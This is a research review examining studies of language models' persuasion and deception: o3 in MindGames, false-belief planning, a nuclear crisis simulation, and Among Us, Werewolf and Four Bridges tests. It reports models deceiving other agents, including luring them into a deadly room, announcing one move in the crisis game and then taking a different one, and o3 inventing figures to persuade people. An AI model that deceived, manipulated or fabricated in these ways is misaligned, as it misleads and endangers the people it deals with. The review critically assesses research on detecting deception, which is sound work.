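An attribute's value is +1 if the target likes it, −1 if the target dislikes it and 0 if the target is indifferent. Effects are also +1, −1 or 0, and any effect the target doesn't know counts as 0. If proposals tie for first place, the bot stays with the one it preferred first. It accepts what the persuader says about the effects and answers questions truthfully, but it never volunteers information. GPT-4o identifies the facts and questions in each message before the program sends a scripted reply.

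In the round below, the proposals concern language models, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes all three attributes. The four unknown effects come from an example by Moore and colleagues, and the five known ones are invented to complete it.

| Effect on | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | None | None | Lowers (unknown to target) |
| Development speed | Raises (unknown to target) | Raises (unknown to target) | Raises |
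| Public trust | None | Raises (unknown to target) | None |

The next table shows how the target scores the proposals after different disclosures.

| What the persuader tells the target | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises development speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because of the tie |
| C lowers safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C, because of the tie |
| Both of these facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
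| All four unknown facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to make A look better and C look worse while keeping quiet about B. A persuader who reveals everything loses, because B is the best proposal for this target. The persuader can't undo revealing too much, because the bot keeps all the information it receives.

The researchers used two versions of the game. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out by asking.

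Suppose a persuader states n of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some. Two facts are needed to win, two would ruin the attempt and five make no difference, so the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of stating both useful ones, given that no harmful fact is stated. The result peaks at 7.5% with six statements. Moore and colleagues used a more generous 10% as their threshold for chance.

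### o3 against a rational bot

Moore, Cooper and colleagues ran three experiments with o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The first used the rational bot, the second used people playing a role, and the third used people with their own opinions. The number of games is in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | Success, target's mind hidden | Success, target's mind revealed |
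|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

Against the bot, o3 did far better than people when the target's mental state was revealed and far worse when it was hidden. The human results come from the 124 people in the 2025 paper, which also tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. o1-preview succeeded in 78% of revealed games and about 18% of hidden ones, better than o3 in both conditions.

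o3 talked more than people did and asked less. In the hidden condition, it stated 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game on average, compared with 2.5 facts and 6.1 questions for people. Timing matters too, because a question is of little use once the persuader has already said too much. In one conversation that the paper prints, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It asked about the target's values only in its fourth message, and learned that the target disliked both of those things. o3 then claimed that the proposals' effects on safety were about ten units and their other effects about three. The game has no such sizes, so this had no effect on the bot, and o3 lost.

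### Why didn't o3 ask first?

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind, with o3 relying on associations between observable situations and what people tend to do, while people can also use a causal model in which beliefs and desires produce actions. On this account, o3 does well in the revealed condition because it can match the stated preferences to the available facts. It fails in the hidden condition because it lacks a model of the target that would show what information is missing and prompt it to ask.

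The paper concedes that other weaknesses could produce the same scores. o3 might have trouble planning several steps ahead, remembering information or keeping track of who knows what. It might also be used to conversation partners who volunteer more information than this bot does.

The game's rules make the hidden condition easier than it looks, because the persuader needs to ask only one question, "Which attributes do you like?" Once persuaders have the answer, they can state every fact that makes A look better to this target or a rival look worse, and say nothing else. This selection gives A its largest possible lead over each rival, so it wins if any selection can. Persuaders don't have to ask what the target already knows, because repeating known facts does no harm.

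This supports Moore and colleagues' view that success in the revealed condition requires little theory of mind. But it also weakens their claim that success in the hidden condition is clear evidence of planning theory of mind, because asking one routine question turns the hidden condition into the revealed one. o3 may have lacked only the habit of finding out what someone wants before trying to persuade them.

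The 2025 paper offers some evidence for this. Moore and colleagues tried several variants of the hidden condition and ran 20 games of each. When o1-preview had to choose its actions from a menu that included asking about the target's knowledge and values, it succeeded in 80% of games, about as often as when it was shown that information. In another variant, seeing one example of a perfectly played game raised its success to 60%. So o1-preview could carry out the whole sequence of asking, selecting and telling once asking was an obvious option. The menu may also have helped by explaining the bot's replies in detail and removing the risk that GPT-4o would misread a message. A written hint that the persuader might ask questions led o1-preview to ask more but did not improve its results.

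The weaker models, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, also asked more questions in these variants, sometimes in every game, but they won no more often. Their success rates in the revealed condition were also low, at 20% or less. They couldn't make good use of the target's answers, whereas o1-preview mostly failed to ask for them.

Memory is an unlikely explanation for o3's failure. A persuader may have to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, which is hard for a person, but o3 had the entire conversation in its prompt. It also did well in the revealed condition, where there was just as much to keep track of. GPT-4o's errors in reading the messages can't explain the gap between the two conditions either, because it read o3's messages in both. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater saw a disclosure.

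The uncooperative bot is a better explanation. People usually mention what they care about when someone tries to persuade them, so a model trained on human conversation may have learned that it doesn't need to ask. The bot's values were also strange, because the researchers varied them at random. The bot might dislike public trust, student achievement or healthy marine ecosystems. Assuming ordinary values is reasonable with real people, but with this bot it will often lead a persuader to choose the wrong facts. Researchers could test this explanation against a missing causal model by having the same bot state its values in its first reply.

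The human results also reflect more than planning theory of mind. Some people won every game and others won none, and the researchers suspect that many participants struggled to read and understand the instructions. People did no better when they were shown the target's mental states. When those states were hidden, people's success rate rose from 0% after the first message to about 20% after the third and 29% after the eighth, which suggests that they adjusted to the bot's replies. The models' success rate hardly changed during the conversation.

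### People are easier to persuade than the bot

In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. Each target received a set of likes and dislikes and earned $1 for choosing the best proposal by those values. The researchers recruited 152 people as persuaders and targets and collected 413 games. They excluded 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't fit the assigned values. That left 184 games, with 35 to 62 for each combination of persuader and condition. They had originally planned for 200.

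o3 now succeeded in 51% of hidden games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. With so few games, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Its lead in the revealed condition, 66% to 35%, is more reliable (p = 0.005).

o3 had not started asking more questions. It asked only 0.4 per game in the hidden condition, even fewer than against the bot, and stated 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after the same disclosures, and found that o3 would have won only 2% of its hidden games. Something other than a good selection of facts must have persuaded most of these targets.

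Part of the answer is how targets break ties. In the round above, a target who learns only that A raises development speed will consider A and C equally good. The bot stays with C, but a person may well switch to A, the proposal the other player is arguing for, and A is better than C for this target. Judged by the targets' assigned values, people almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better.

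People also volunteered information that the bot would have revealed only when asked. Rhetoric probably helped persuade them too. If the volunteered information were the whole explanation, persuaders would have used it to choose better facts, and those facts would have convinced the bot as well. In one conversation about school lunches, the target preferred a proposal that gave students more choice. o3 replied that too many choices lead children to pick less healthy food and throw more of it away. This reply presented something the target liked as a drawback, which would not work on the bot.

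The 7.5% figure for chance is too low when the target is a person, because someone choosing at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time. Human persuaders succeeded about that often, but random choice can't be the main reason. The targets chose differently from the bot 39% of the time, and the success rates imply that they nearly always picked the persuader's proposal when they did. If they had been choosing at random, they would have picked the third proposal just as often.

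### Real opinions and very few games

The third experiment used people's own values. Before playing, targets said in a survey whether they would like each attribute to increase or decrease, and the researchers converted the answers into likes and dislikes. Persuaders in the revealed condition saw the survey answers. They could now also win by changing what a target cared about.

The study included 79 participants and 422 games. The researchers excluded 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the target's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey, leaving 146. Three quarters of o3's completed games were excluded because of this mismatch. Its 94% success rate in the revealed condition is based on 17 wins in 18 games.

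o3's lead over human persuaders in the revealed condition was significant with or without the mismatched games (p = 0.013 without them), though only narrowly missed significance without them after a correction for testing several hypotheses. In the hidden condition, o3's 43% and people's 37% were too close to tell apart, but o3 was ahead when the researchers put the mismatched games back. The apparent jump in o3's own success from 43% to 94% is less secure, because it was no longer significant with those games included. It is therefore weak evidence that knowing a real person's mind helps o3 as much as knowing the bot's did.

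o3 again asked little, with 0.6 questions per hidden game against 1.3 for people, and stated about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded by flooding the conversation with information. Their statistics give this little support. Once they allowed for who the persuader was and whether the target's mind was revealed, the number of different facts stated didn't predict success in either experiment with people. Longer messages went with less success in the second.

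But that count covers only the nine facts in the game, and o3 also invented details. In a conversation about ocean energy, a target asked how proposal B would help marine life. o3 answered that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and later put the risk to local fish and birds at under 0.01% a year. The game specified only whether each proposal would improve or harm marine ecosystems. Invented details don't help against the bot, but they can make a proposal sound well planned to a person, so o3's results may partly measure how fluently it invents them.

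Not asking may also have been more reasonable here, because most people probably want healthy oceans and public trust, so a persuader who assumes this will usually be right. That assumption is a kind of prediction about the target, but it comes from general knowledge of people rather than from anything this person has said.

The results also don't show how o3 would do with more careful listeners. The elaboration likelihood model, an influential psychological theory of persuasion, distinguishes between people who weigh the content of a message and people who go by cues such as confidence. Moore and colleagues expect human persuaders to do better than o3 with people who weigh the content, but they haven't tested this.

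### Creating beliefs without saying anything

A player can also influence beliefs by controlling what people see. Slater and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with NCP-ExploreToM (NCP means "non-conversational planning"), which reverses the task in the ExploreToM stories. The model receives a list of beliefs the characters should end up with and has to bring them about by moving people and objects between rooms.

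One of their examples has three goals. Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room, she must be in the cafeteria, and the laptop must be in the reception. The solution takes three steps:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

Here the player causes a false belief like the one in the Sally-Anne story, instead of answering a question about it. The player can also put objects into containers, take them out, or change a property such as the laptop's charge. Characters go wherever the player sends them and believe only what they have seen.

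The harder tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or combined up to three such sets of goals. Each of the 120 combinations of goals appeared in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. In 160 of them every belief had to be true, and in the other 440 at least one had to be false. Six models attempted all 600, and 40 people did 15 each.

For comparison, the next table includes scores on the question-and-answer versions of the false-belief tasks, where the goals had already been achieved in the story. The true-belief figures are calculated from the published variances and differences.

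| Player | Creating only true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 completed about 80% of all the tasks and was the only model to outperform people overall. The comparison was fair to people, who used a drag-and-drop picture because participants in a pilot had done badly with text. The researchers also screened out anyone who couldn't pass two easy practice tasks. GPT-5 did worse on longer tasks, completing between 60% and 70% of those that combined three, four or five sets of goals.

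Slater and colleagues also report that people's success varied less across settings than the stronger models' did, which might mean that people have a more general skill. But each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, and GPT-5's success on them varied about as much as it would by chance alone.

### False beliefs take more planning

Every player was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety, since a model that struggles to create false beliefs should be worse at deception. But the two Haiku models, small models from 2024, created true beliefs about as well as human players and almost never created a false one, which suggests the less comforting explanation that creating true beliefs takes no planning. Everybody starts in the same room, so a player who keeps people together will give them true beliefs. To create a false belief,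 the player has to let someone see one thing and then hide a change from them.

The gap may therefore reflect the extra planning more than any reluctance to deceive. It was also only 8 points for GPT-5, so it offers little reassurance about stronger models. Bluffing takes much the same skill, but the player must also convince an opponent who may suspect a bluff.

### Answering questions and acting

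Question-and-answer tests would have wrongly ranked the four strongest models' ability to create false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at answering questions but last of the four at creating false beliefs. GPT-5 was the best at creating them by a wide margin, despite coming last at answering questions. Claude Opus 4.1 answered all the questions correctly for 222 tasks that it then failed to carry out.

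This gap may reflect limits in planning, even if those models understood how people form beliefs. A model can answer questions one at a time, but when it acts, it has to achieve all the goals together, and a move that gives one person the right belief may spoil another's. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models failed to use what they knew about minds.

GPT-5 did about equally well in both versions, but not on the same tasks. It failed the questions for 102 of the false-belief tasks and still completed 74 of those tasks (73%), close to its overall success rate of 80%. Failing the questions predicted failing the task much better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 31% of the tasks whose questions it had failed, against 48% overall.

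Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 was different, but suggest that training models to act as agents may have made tasks in this format easier for them. Acting may also have been easier than answering the questions, which required GPT-5 to follow a sequence of events that a program had written. As the player, it could take a short, simple route to the same beliefs.

### Finding out a mind and controlling what it sees

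o3's 6% in MindGames and GPT-5's 80% in NCP-ExploreToM seem to give opposite answers about whether language models can plan changes to beliefs. But the two tasks put the difficulty in different places.

| | MindGames, hidden condition | NCP-ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| What the target believes at the start | The persuader must find out | Follows from the rules and the starting scene |
| What the target wants | The persuader must find out | Makes no difference |
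| How beliefs change | The persuader states facts | The player controls everything people see |
| What counts as success | The target makes a certain choice | The target holds a certain belief |

In NCP-ExploreToM, the model never has to discover anyone's state of mind, because it causes every event from which the characters form beliefs. The closest equivalent in MindGames is the revealed condition, where o3 succeeded 65% of the time against the bot. Together, these results suggest that reasoning models from 2025 could often plan how to change someone's beliefs when they knew that person's initial state of mind. GPT-5.4 likewise chose well in hide-and-seek when researchers told it what the opponent believed.

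The MindGames results also fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' account of o3 as good at interpretation and weak at manipulation. When the bot's mental state was revealed, o3 was nearly three times as successful as people at choosing what to say to influence it. o3 failed when it had to gather that information first. Wang and colleagues could still call this a proactive failure, since asking questions is an action, but the remedy would be to ask earlier, and training in manipulation might not help with that.

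The contrast may be due to the models as well as the tasks, since GPT-5 came out four months after o3. Testing GPT-5 or a later model on the hidden condition of MindGames would show how much of the contrast is due to the model. To test the effect of the task instead, some characters in NCP-ExploreToM could see things before the player arrives, so that the player has to ask what they know. One well-timed question is enough to make the hidden condition easy, so a newer model could do much better than o3 with only a small change in behavior. o3's 6% is therefore a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.

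## Deception and detection in long strategic games

The target in MindGames never lies or plans a countermove. In longer games, both sides predict each other's actions, announce intentions and try to mislead each other over many turns, and each can study what the other did earlier. These games are closer to real conflicts, but their results are harder to trace to a particular skill.

### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

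Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. Reflection: it assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. Forecast: it predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
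3. Decision: it gave a public signal of what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a hidden score from −95 to 1000. Border incursions scored 50, all-out conventional war 100 and a tactical nuclear strike 450. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game outright.

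The table gives the main results. The win–loss records leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Opponent's action minus forecast, on average | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Own action within 50 points of own signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
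| Own action well above signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Own action well below signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Wins–losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins–losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |

### How good were the forecasts?

Payne describes the models as generally accurate predictors, but doesn't compare them with a simple forecast, such as "the opponent will do the same as last turn". Without that comparison, an average error of 85 points is hard to judge. The 50-point margin is also easy to meet at the bottom of the ladder. Someone who forecast border incursions every turn would be within 50 points of every conventional action, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. At the nuclear end, neighbouring options are up to 150 points apart.

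The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from that one calm game. The direction of the errors is more informative than their size. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its opponents, while Gemini tended to expect too little.

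Some of the largest forecasting errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was ahead on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities, which scores 850, and won. Payne concludes that the models could recognise danger signs and still make inaccurate forecasts.

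The models may not have underestimated the danger, since they had to name a single action and had no way to express the risk of others. The most likely action can be mild even when there is a serious risk of a drastic one. If Claude put the chance of a demonstration at 50% and that of a city threat at 30%, it was right to name the demonstration. Asking the models for a probability for each option would show whether they had underestimated the danger.

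### Signals that arrive too late to deceive

Payne treats the gaps between signal and action as evidence of deliberate deception, with Claude as the main example. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200. But 70% of its actions between 200 and 500, and 60% of those above 500, went further than it had announced. In Payne's account, Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once they were high.

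The order of events in a turn makes this doubtful. According to the paper's step-by-step description, neither side sees the other's signal until both have committed to their actions, though another passage contradicts this by calling the signals a channel of communication within the turn. If the step-by-step description is right, the opponent learns of a false signal and the real action together, so the signal can't mislead anyone about that turn's move. It can only affect the player's reputation, which a false signal harms.

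Sorting the gaps by the level of the action also makes a pattern like Claude's likely. If a player picked its signal and its action independently and at random from low, middle and high, two thirds of its high actions would exceed the signal and none would fall short, because no signal is higher than "high". Claude's figures for actions above 500 were 60% and 0%. At the low end, the 50-point margin makes it easy for an action to match its signal. Sorting by signal would be more useful, because an opponent wants to know what action usually follows a given signal.

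Accidents also make the record harder to interpret. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only that player knew when this happened. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that these accidents, which could only escalate, happened 46 times and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the tournament.

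One of those two wars is also Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. On its final turn, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1000. The paper lists this turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000. If the gap statistics count accidents in the same way, they overstate how often the models went beyond their signals, though accidents are too rare to explain most of Claude's gaps.

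### Did the models think about each other unprompted?

The simulation's design seems to have prompted the models' assessments of each other, although Payne writes that the models produced them "unprompted as part of their decision process". In every reflection phase, the model had to assess whether the opponent's signals matched its actions, whether it followed through on threats, and how well it predicted the model's own moves. In the next phase, the model had to give a forecast with reasons, and then, along with its action, a statement relating the action to the forecast. The simulation even supplied the idea of a gap between word and deed, by showing each player the opponent's recent signals and actions and labelling them as matching or not.

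Some of the quoted insights were already in the briefing. On turn 3 of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's "leadership profile suggests erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". The intelligence briefing for GPT-5.2's side had already attributed all three traits to the opposing leader, though Payne presents the assessment as having emerged organically. Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool likewise fit a leader whose profile listed "unpredictable" as a trait.

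Other passages go beyond the briefing. After an accidental escalation, Claude reasoned that the opponent didn't know it was unintended and might take it for part of a plan, which would give cover to the deliberate escalation Claude was about to make. This requires tracking what the opponent doesn't know. The models also behaved quite differently from one another under identical instructions. So the simulation is reasonable evidence that these models can reason about an opponent's beliefs when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted.

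The request may have changed how the models played, as it did for GPT-4.1 in the inspection game. Asking them only for an action in the crisis game would show how often they bring up the opponent's beliefs without being asked, and whether they play differently.

### What the written reasoning shows about a move

Payne argues that the reasoning probably did inform the moves, because the models wrote their reflections and forecasts first and could refer to them when deciding. This order means that a model couldn't have written its forecast to fit a move it had already announced, but it doesn't show that the forecast affected the move. The model's private rationale is even weaker evidence, because the model wrote it in the same response as the action.

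The paper gives evidence both for and against the idea that a model's stated reasoning guides its actions. In 10 of its 14 games, the furthest Claude escalated was threatening to destroy cities. It never chose to carry out such a strike, and it explained that the threat showed resolve without using strategic weapons. The explanation fits the behaviour, but a model with a fixed habit of stopping at that point could have written the same words. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described how its position was deteriorating but remained as restrained as before.

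Researchers could settle much of this by changing a model's forecast between the second and third phases. If they replaced a forecast of a conventional attack with one of a nuclear attack, a move that depended on the forecast should change. Xie and colleagues made a similar change when they told GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief.

### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If the six wins were spread at random across the twelve games, all six would land in deadline games about 3% of the time. The reversal is therefore probably real, but its cause is less clear. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories. In one deadline scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Another included the line "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also faced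 different opponents, playing Claude in three of the four games without a deadline and Gemini in five of the eight with one.

Winning also doesn't show that a model understood its opponent. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one. This increase alone could explain most of its wins. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English, and the amount of escalation may depend on details such as language. The twenty-one games show that the same model can play very differently in different scenarios, but they are too few to rank the three models as forecasters or deceivers.

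### Hidden-role games

Hidden-role games make deception easier to study because players on one side have to deceive the others, who have to detect the deception. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves who kill a villager each night, and by day everyone discusses whom to vote out. In Avalon, a hidden minority tries to sabotage the majority's quests. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship, and one or two impostors kill them while pretending to work. After someone finds a body, the survivors meet to talk and vote.

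*Understanding Large Language Models* describes early results from a similar game, Hoodwinked, in which killers played by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than killers played by smaller models.

Two studies of Among Us scored the roles separately and reached opposite conclusions about whether models deceive better than they detect. If they do, that would conflict with o3's better results as defender in Taboo.

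### Among Us scored by wins

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model a deception rating for its games as impostor and a detection rating for its games as crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. For an impostor with rating Rᵢ facing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, the expected chance of winning is

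E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400))

After the game, the rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected chance of winning. For an impostor rated 1,500 against crewmates who average 1,700, E is 0.24, so a win adds about 24 points and a loss takes away about 8.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than other models, but small and large models had similar detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have improved more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

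Part of that difference may come from the number of players on each side. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, drawn at random from the 18 models. A single good crewmate therefore has less effect on the result than a single good impostor, and the crew can also win by finishing its tasks. Detection ratings would then be close together even if some models were much better at detection than others. The ratings also compare models only with one another and don't put deception and detection on a common scale, so a model that ranks higher as an impostor than as a crewmate isn't necessarily better at deceiving than at detecting.

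### Among Us scored by beliefs

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured beliefs directly. The study covered 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 8,718 games. Before and after each meeting, every player stated the probability that each of the others was an impostor. A crewmate's detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of these probabilities. An impostor's deception score is

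ΔS = average of (suspicion before the meeting − suspicion after it)

taken over the crewmates. A positive score means that the crewmates became less suspicious of the impostor.

Mirakhor concludes that "detection is solved but deception is not". All 21 models had negative deception scores when they played against copies of themselves, from −0.005 to −0.167, though impostors still won about 26% of these games. In games between different models, a model's win rate as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22) and more strongly with a measure that combined kills with survival (0.47). Some correlation with that measure was inevitable, because impostors win by killing.

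Neither half of this conclusion is secure. A meeting brings together what everyone has seen, so sensible crewmates should on average leave it more suspicious of the real impostor, however well the impostor lies. Suppose a crewmate's suspicion of the impostor starts at 25%, and the other players' testimony alone would raise it to 60%. An impostor whose alibi limits the rise to 35% has lied very effectively, but scores −0.10 because suspicion still rose. A fairer measure would compare the crewmates' suspicion with what it would have been if the impostor had said nothing.

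The next table compares the detection scores with a baseline, which is the score of a crewmate who knows how many impostors there are and gives every other player the same probability of being an impostor. The baseline is calculated for the start of a game and changes somewhat as players die.

| Players | Crew wins | Average detection score | Score with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 94% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
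| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 92% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 46% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 65% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

The models were moderately better at detecting a single impostor than someone who suspected everybody equally, but no better when there were two impostors.

The simulator also helped the crewmates by checking players' claims about where they had been against its own records, and it could add "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt. It helped impostors by suggesting alibis and rejecting speeches in which they gave themselves away. The scores therefore reflect this help as well as the models' own abilities. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which moves Among Us into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, similarly objects that earlier studies used a single fixed set of prompts and memory tools, so researchers can't tell whether a result comes from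 the language model or from the set-up.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the weak link between lying and winning more credible. Across its 1,100 games, impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning. This also weakens the case that reasoning models are better deceivers. They may earn their high deception ratings by killing efficiently and avoiding witnesses, which takes planning and some idea of what other players can see, but little skill at lying.

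### Willing to deceive and good at it

A model may also score badly as a deceiver because it prefers not to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) measures that preference in newer models. In its test, one agent learns which room is deadly and can either warn the others or let one of them walk in. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent. Grok more often kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone in that room.

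Deception rates ranged from 6% to 90% among GPT models and from 59% to 100% among Claude models, so a model's maker was a poor guide to its behaviour. These rates don't show how well a model deceives when it tries. Hidden-role games reduce this problem by assigning the deceptive role, but a reluctant model may still play it half-heartedly, and its low rating could then be mistaken for a lack of skill.

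### Werewolf tournaments, and Diplomacy before them

Public tournaments show which models win more clearly than why they win. In *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the French startup Foaster.ai describes a tournament in which each pair of seven models played ten Werewolf matches. It rated the models separately as wolves and villagers. GPT-5 came first with a win rate of 96.7%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which works out to 58 wins in 60 matches. If GPT-5 played each side equally often, it won at least 28 of 30 matches in each role, so it had no serious weakness in deceiving those opponents or detecting their deception.

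Google and the data-science platform Kaggle run another Werewolf leaderboard. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows the standings of 22 January 2026, with one overall rating per model and no separate ratings by role. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the leaderboard.

Scoring individual statements measures deception and detection more directly. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark that scores lying and lie detection separately, starts from the view that models deceive convincingly but detect deception poorly. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Five language models acting as judges were 61% to 70% accurate on a shared set of examples.

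The judges may not have needed to think about anyone's beliefs, because wolves also sounded different from villagers, using more words of both certainty and uncertainty. When the researchers told six models that they were wolves but asked them to speak with a villager's aims, the models' language still became more certain and more emotional. Cui and colleagues stress that they never checked whether statements were true, so their results concern how wolves talk, whether or not they are lying.

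In ordinary Werewolf, every suspicious cue points towards the wolves, so a model can do well by voting for whoever sounds guilty. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tries to block this shortcut by adding a Jester, a role that traditionally wins by getting voted out. The model then also has to reason about why a player would want to sound guilty.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, is older than all of these and is the best-known success in a game of talk and betrayal. It plays Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. It reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning. Payne notes that an earlier program had already reached superhuman play in a version without communication. So good results in Diplomacy, as in Among Us, can depend heavily on choosing moves well and don't by themselves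 show skill at deceiving people.

### Would better theory of mind help defenders more?

Some people who work on AI safety hope that better theory of mind would help defenders more than manipulators. They argue that a defender has the simpler task of recognising that someone has hostile aims, whereas a manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it as the victim responds. Recognition may be enough, because a model that spots a scam can end the conversation or warn others.

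Mirakhor's results offer some support for the argument, since larger open models were better at detection in games between different models but no better at lowering suspicion. But these scores are hard to interpret because the simulator gives lie alerts and there was no comparison with a silent impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings point the other way, though the same reservations about what wins measure apply. Neither study tests the argument directly, because neither changed a model's theory of mind while keeping everything else the same.

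Recognizing deception is also less useful if the defender doesn't act on it, as Robinson and colleagues found with malicious advice. A suspicious defender will also distrust some honest partners. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time about both honest and dishonest partners, roughly the best result among Cui and colleagues' judges, and 50 of 1,000 partners are dishonest. It will flag 35 of the dishonest partners along with 285 honest ones, so about nine in ten alarms will be false. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads to a quick check, but very harmful if it ends the relationship. *Four Bridges* records how often agents doubt honest warnings about the deadly room, where too much suspicion can be fatal.

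Better theory of mind also helps manipulators foresee and avoid what will look suspicious, which makes their deception harder to detect. Hidden-role games make detection look easier than it is in a scam, because the honest players outnumber the liars and can compare notes, while a scam victim is often alone.

Defenders may have an advantage that doesn't depend on theory of mind. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Microsoft's Phi-4, using examples from outside the game Among Us. One classifier then scored 0.99 at detecting deception in the game (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It may partly have detected that the model was playing an impostor, since the "impostor" and "deceptive" labels nearly coincide. The method requires access to the other model's activations, which a company has for its own models but not for a stranger's.

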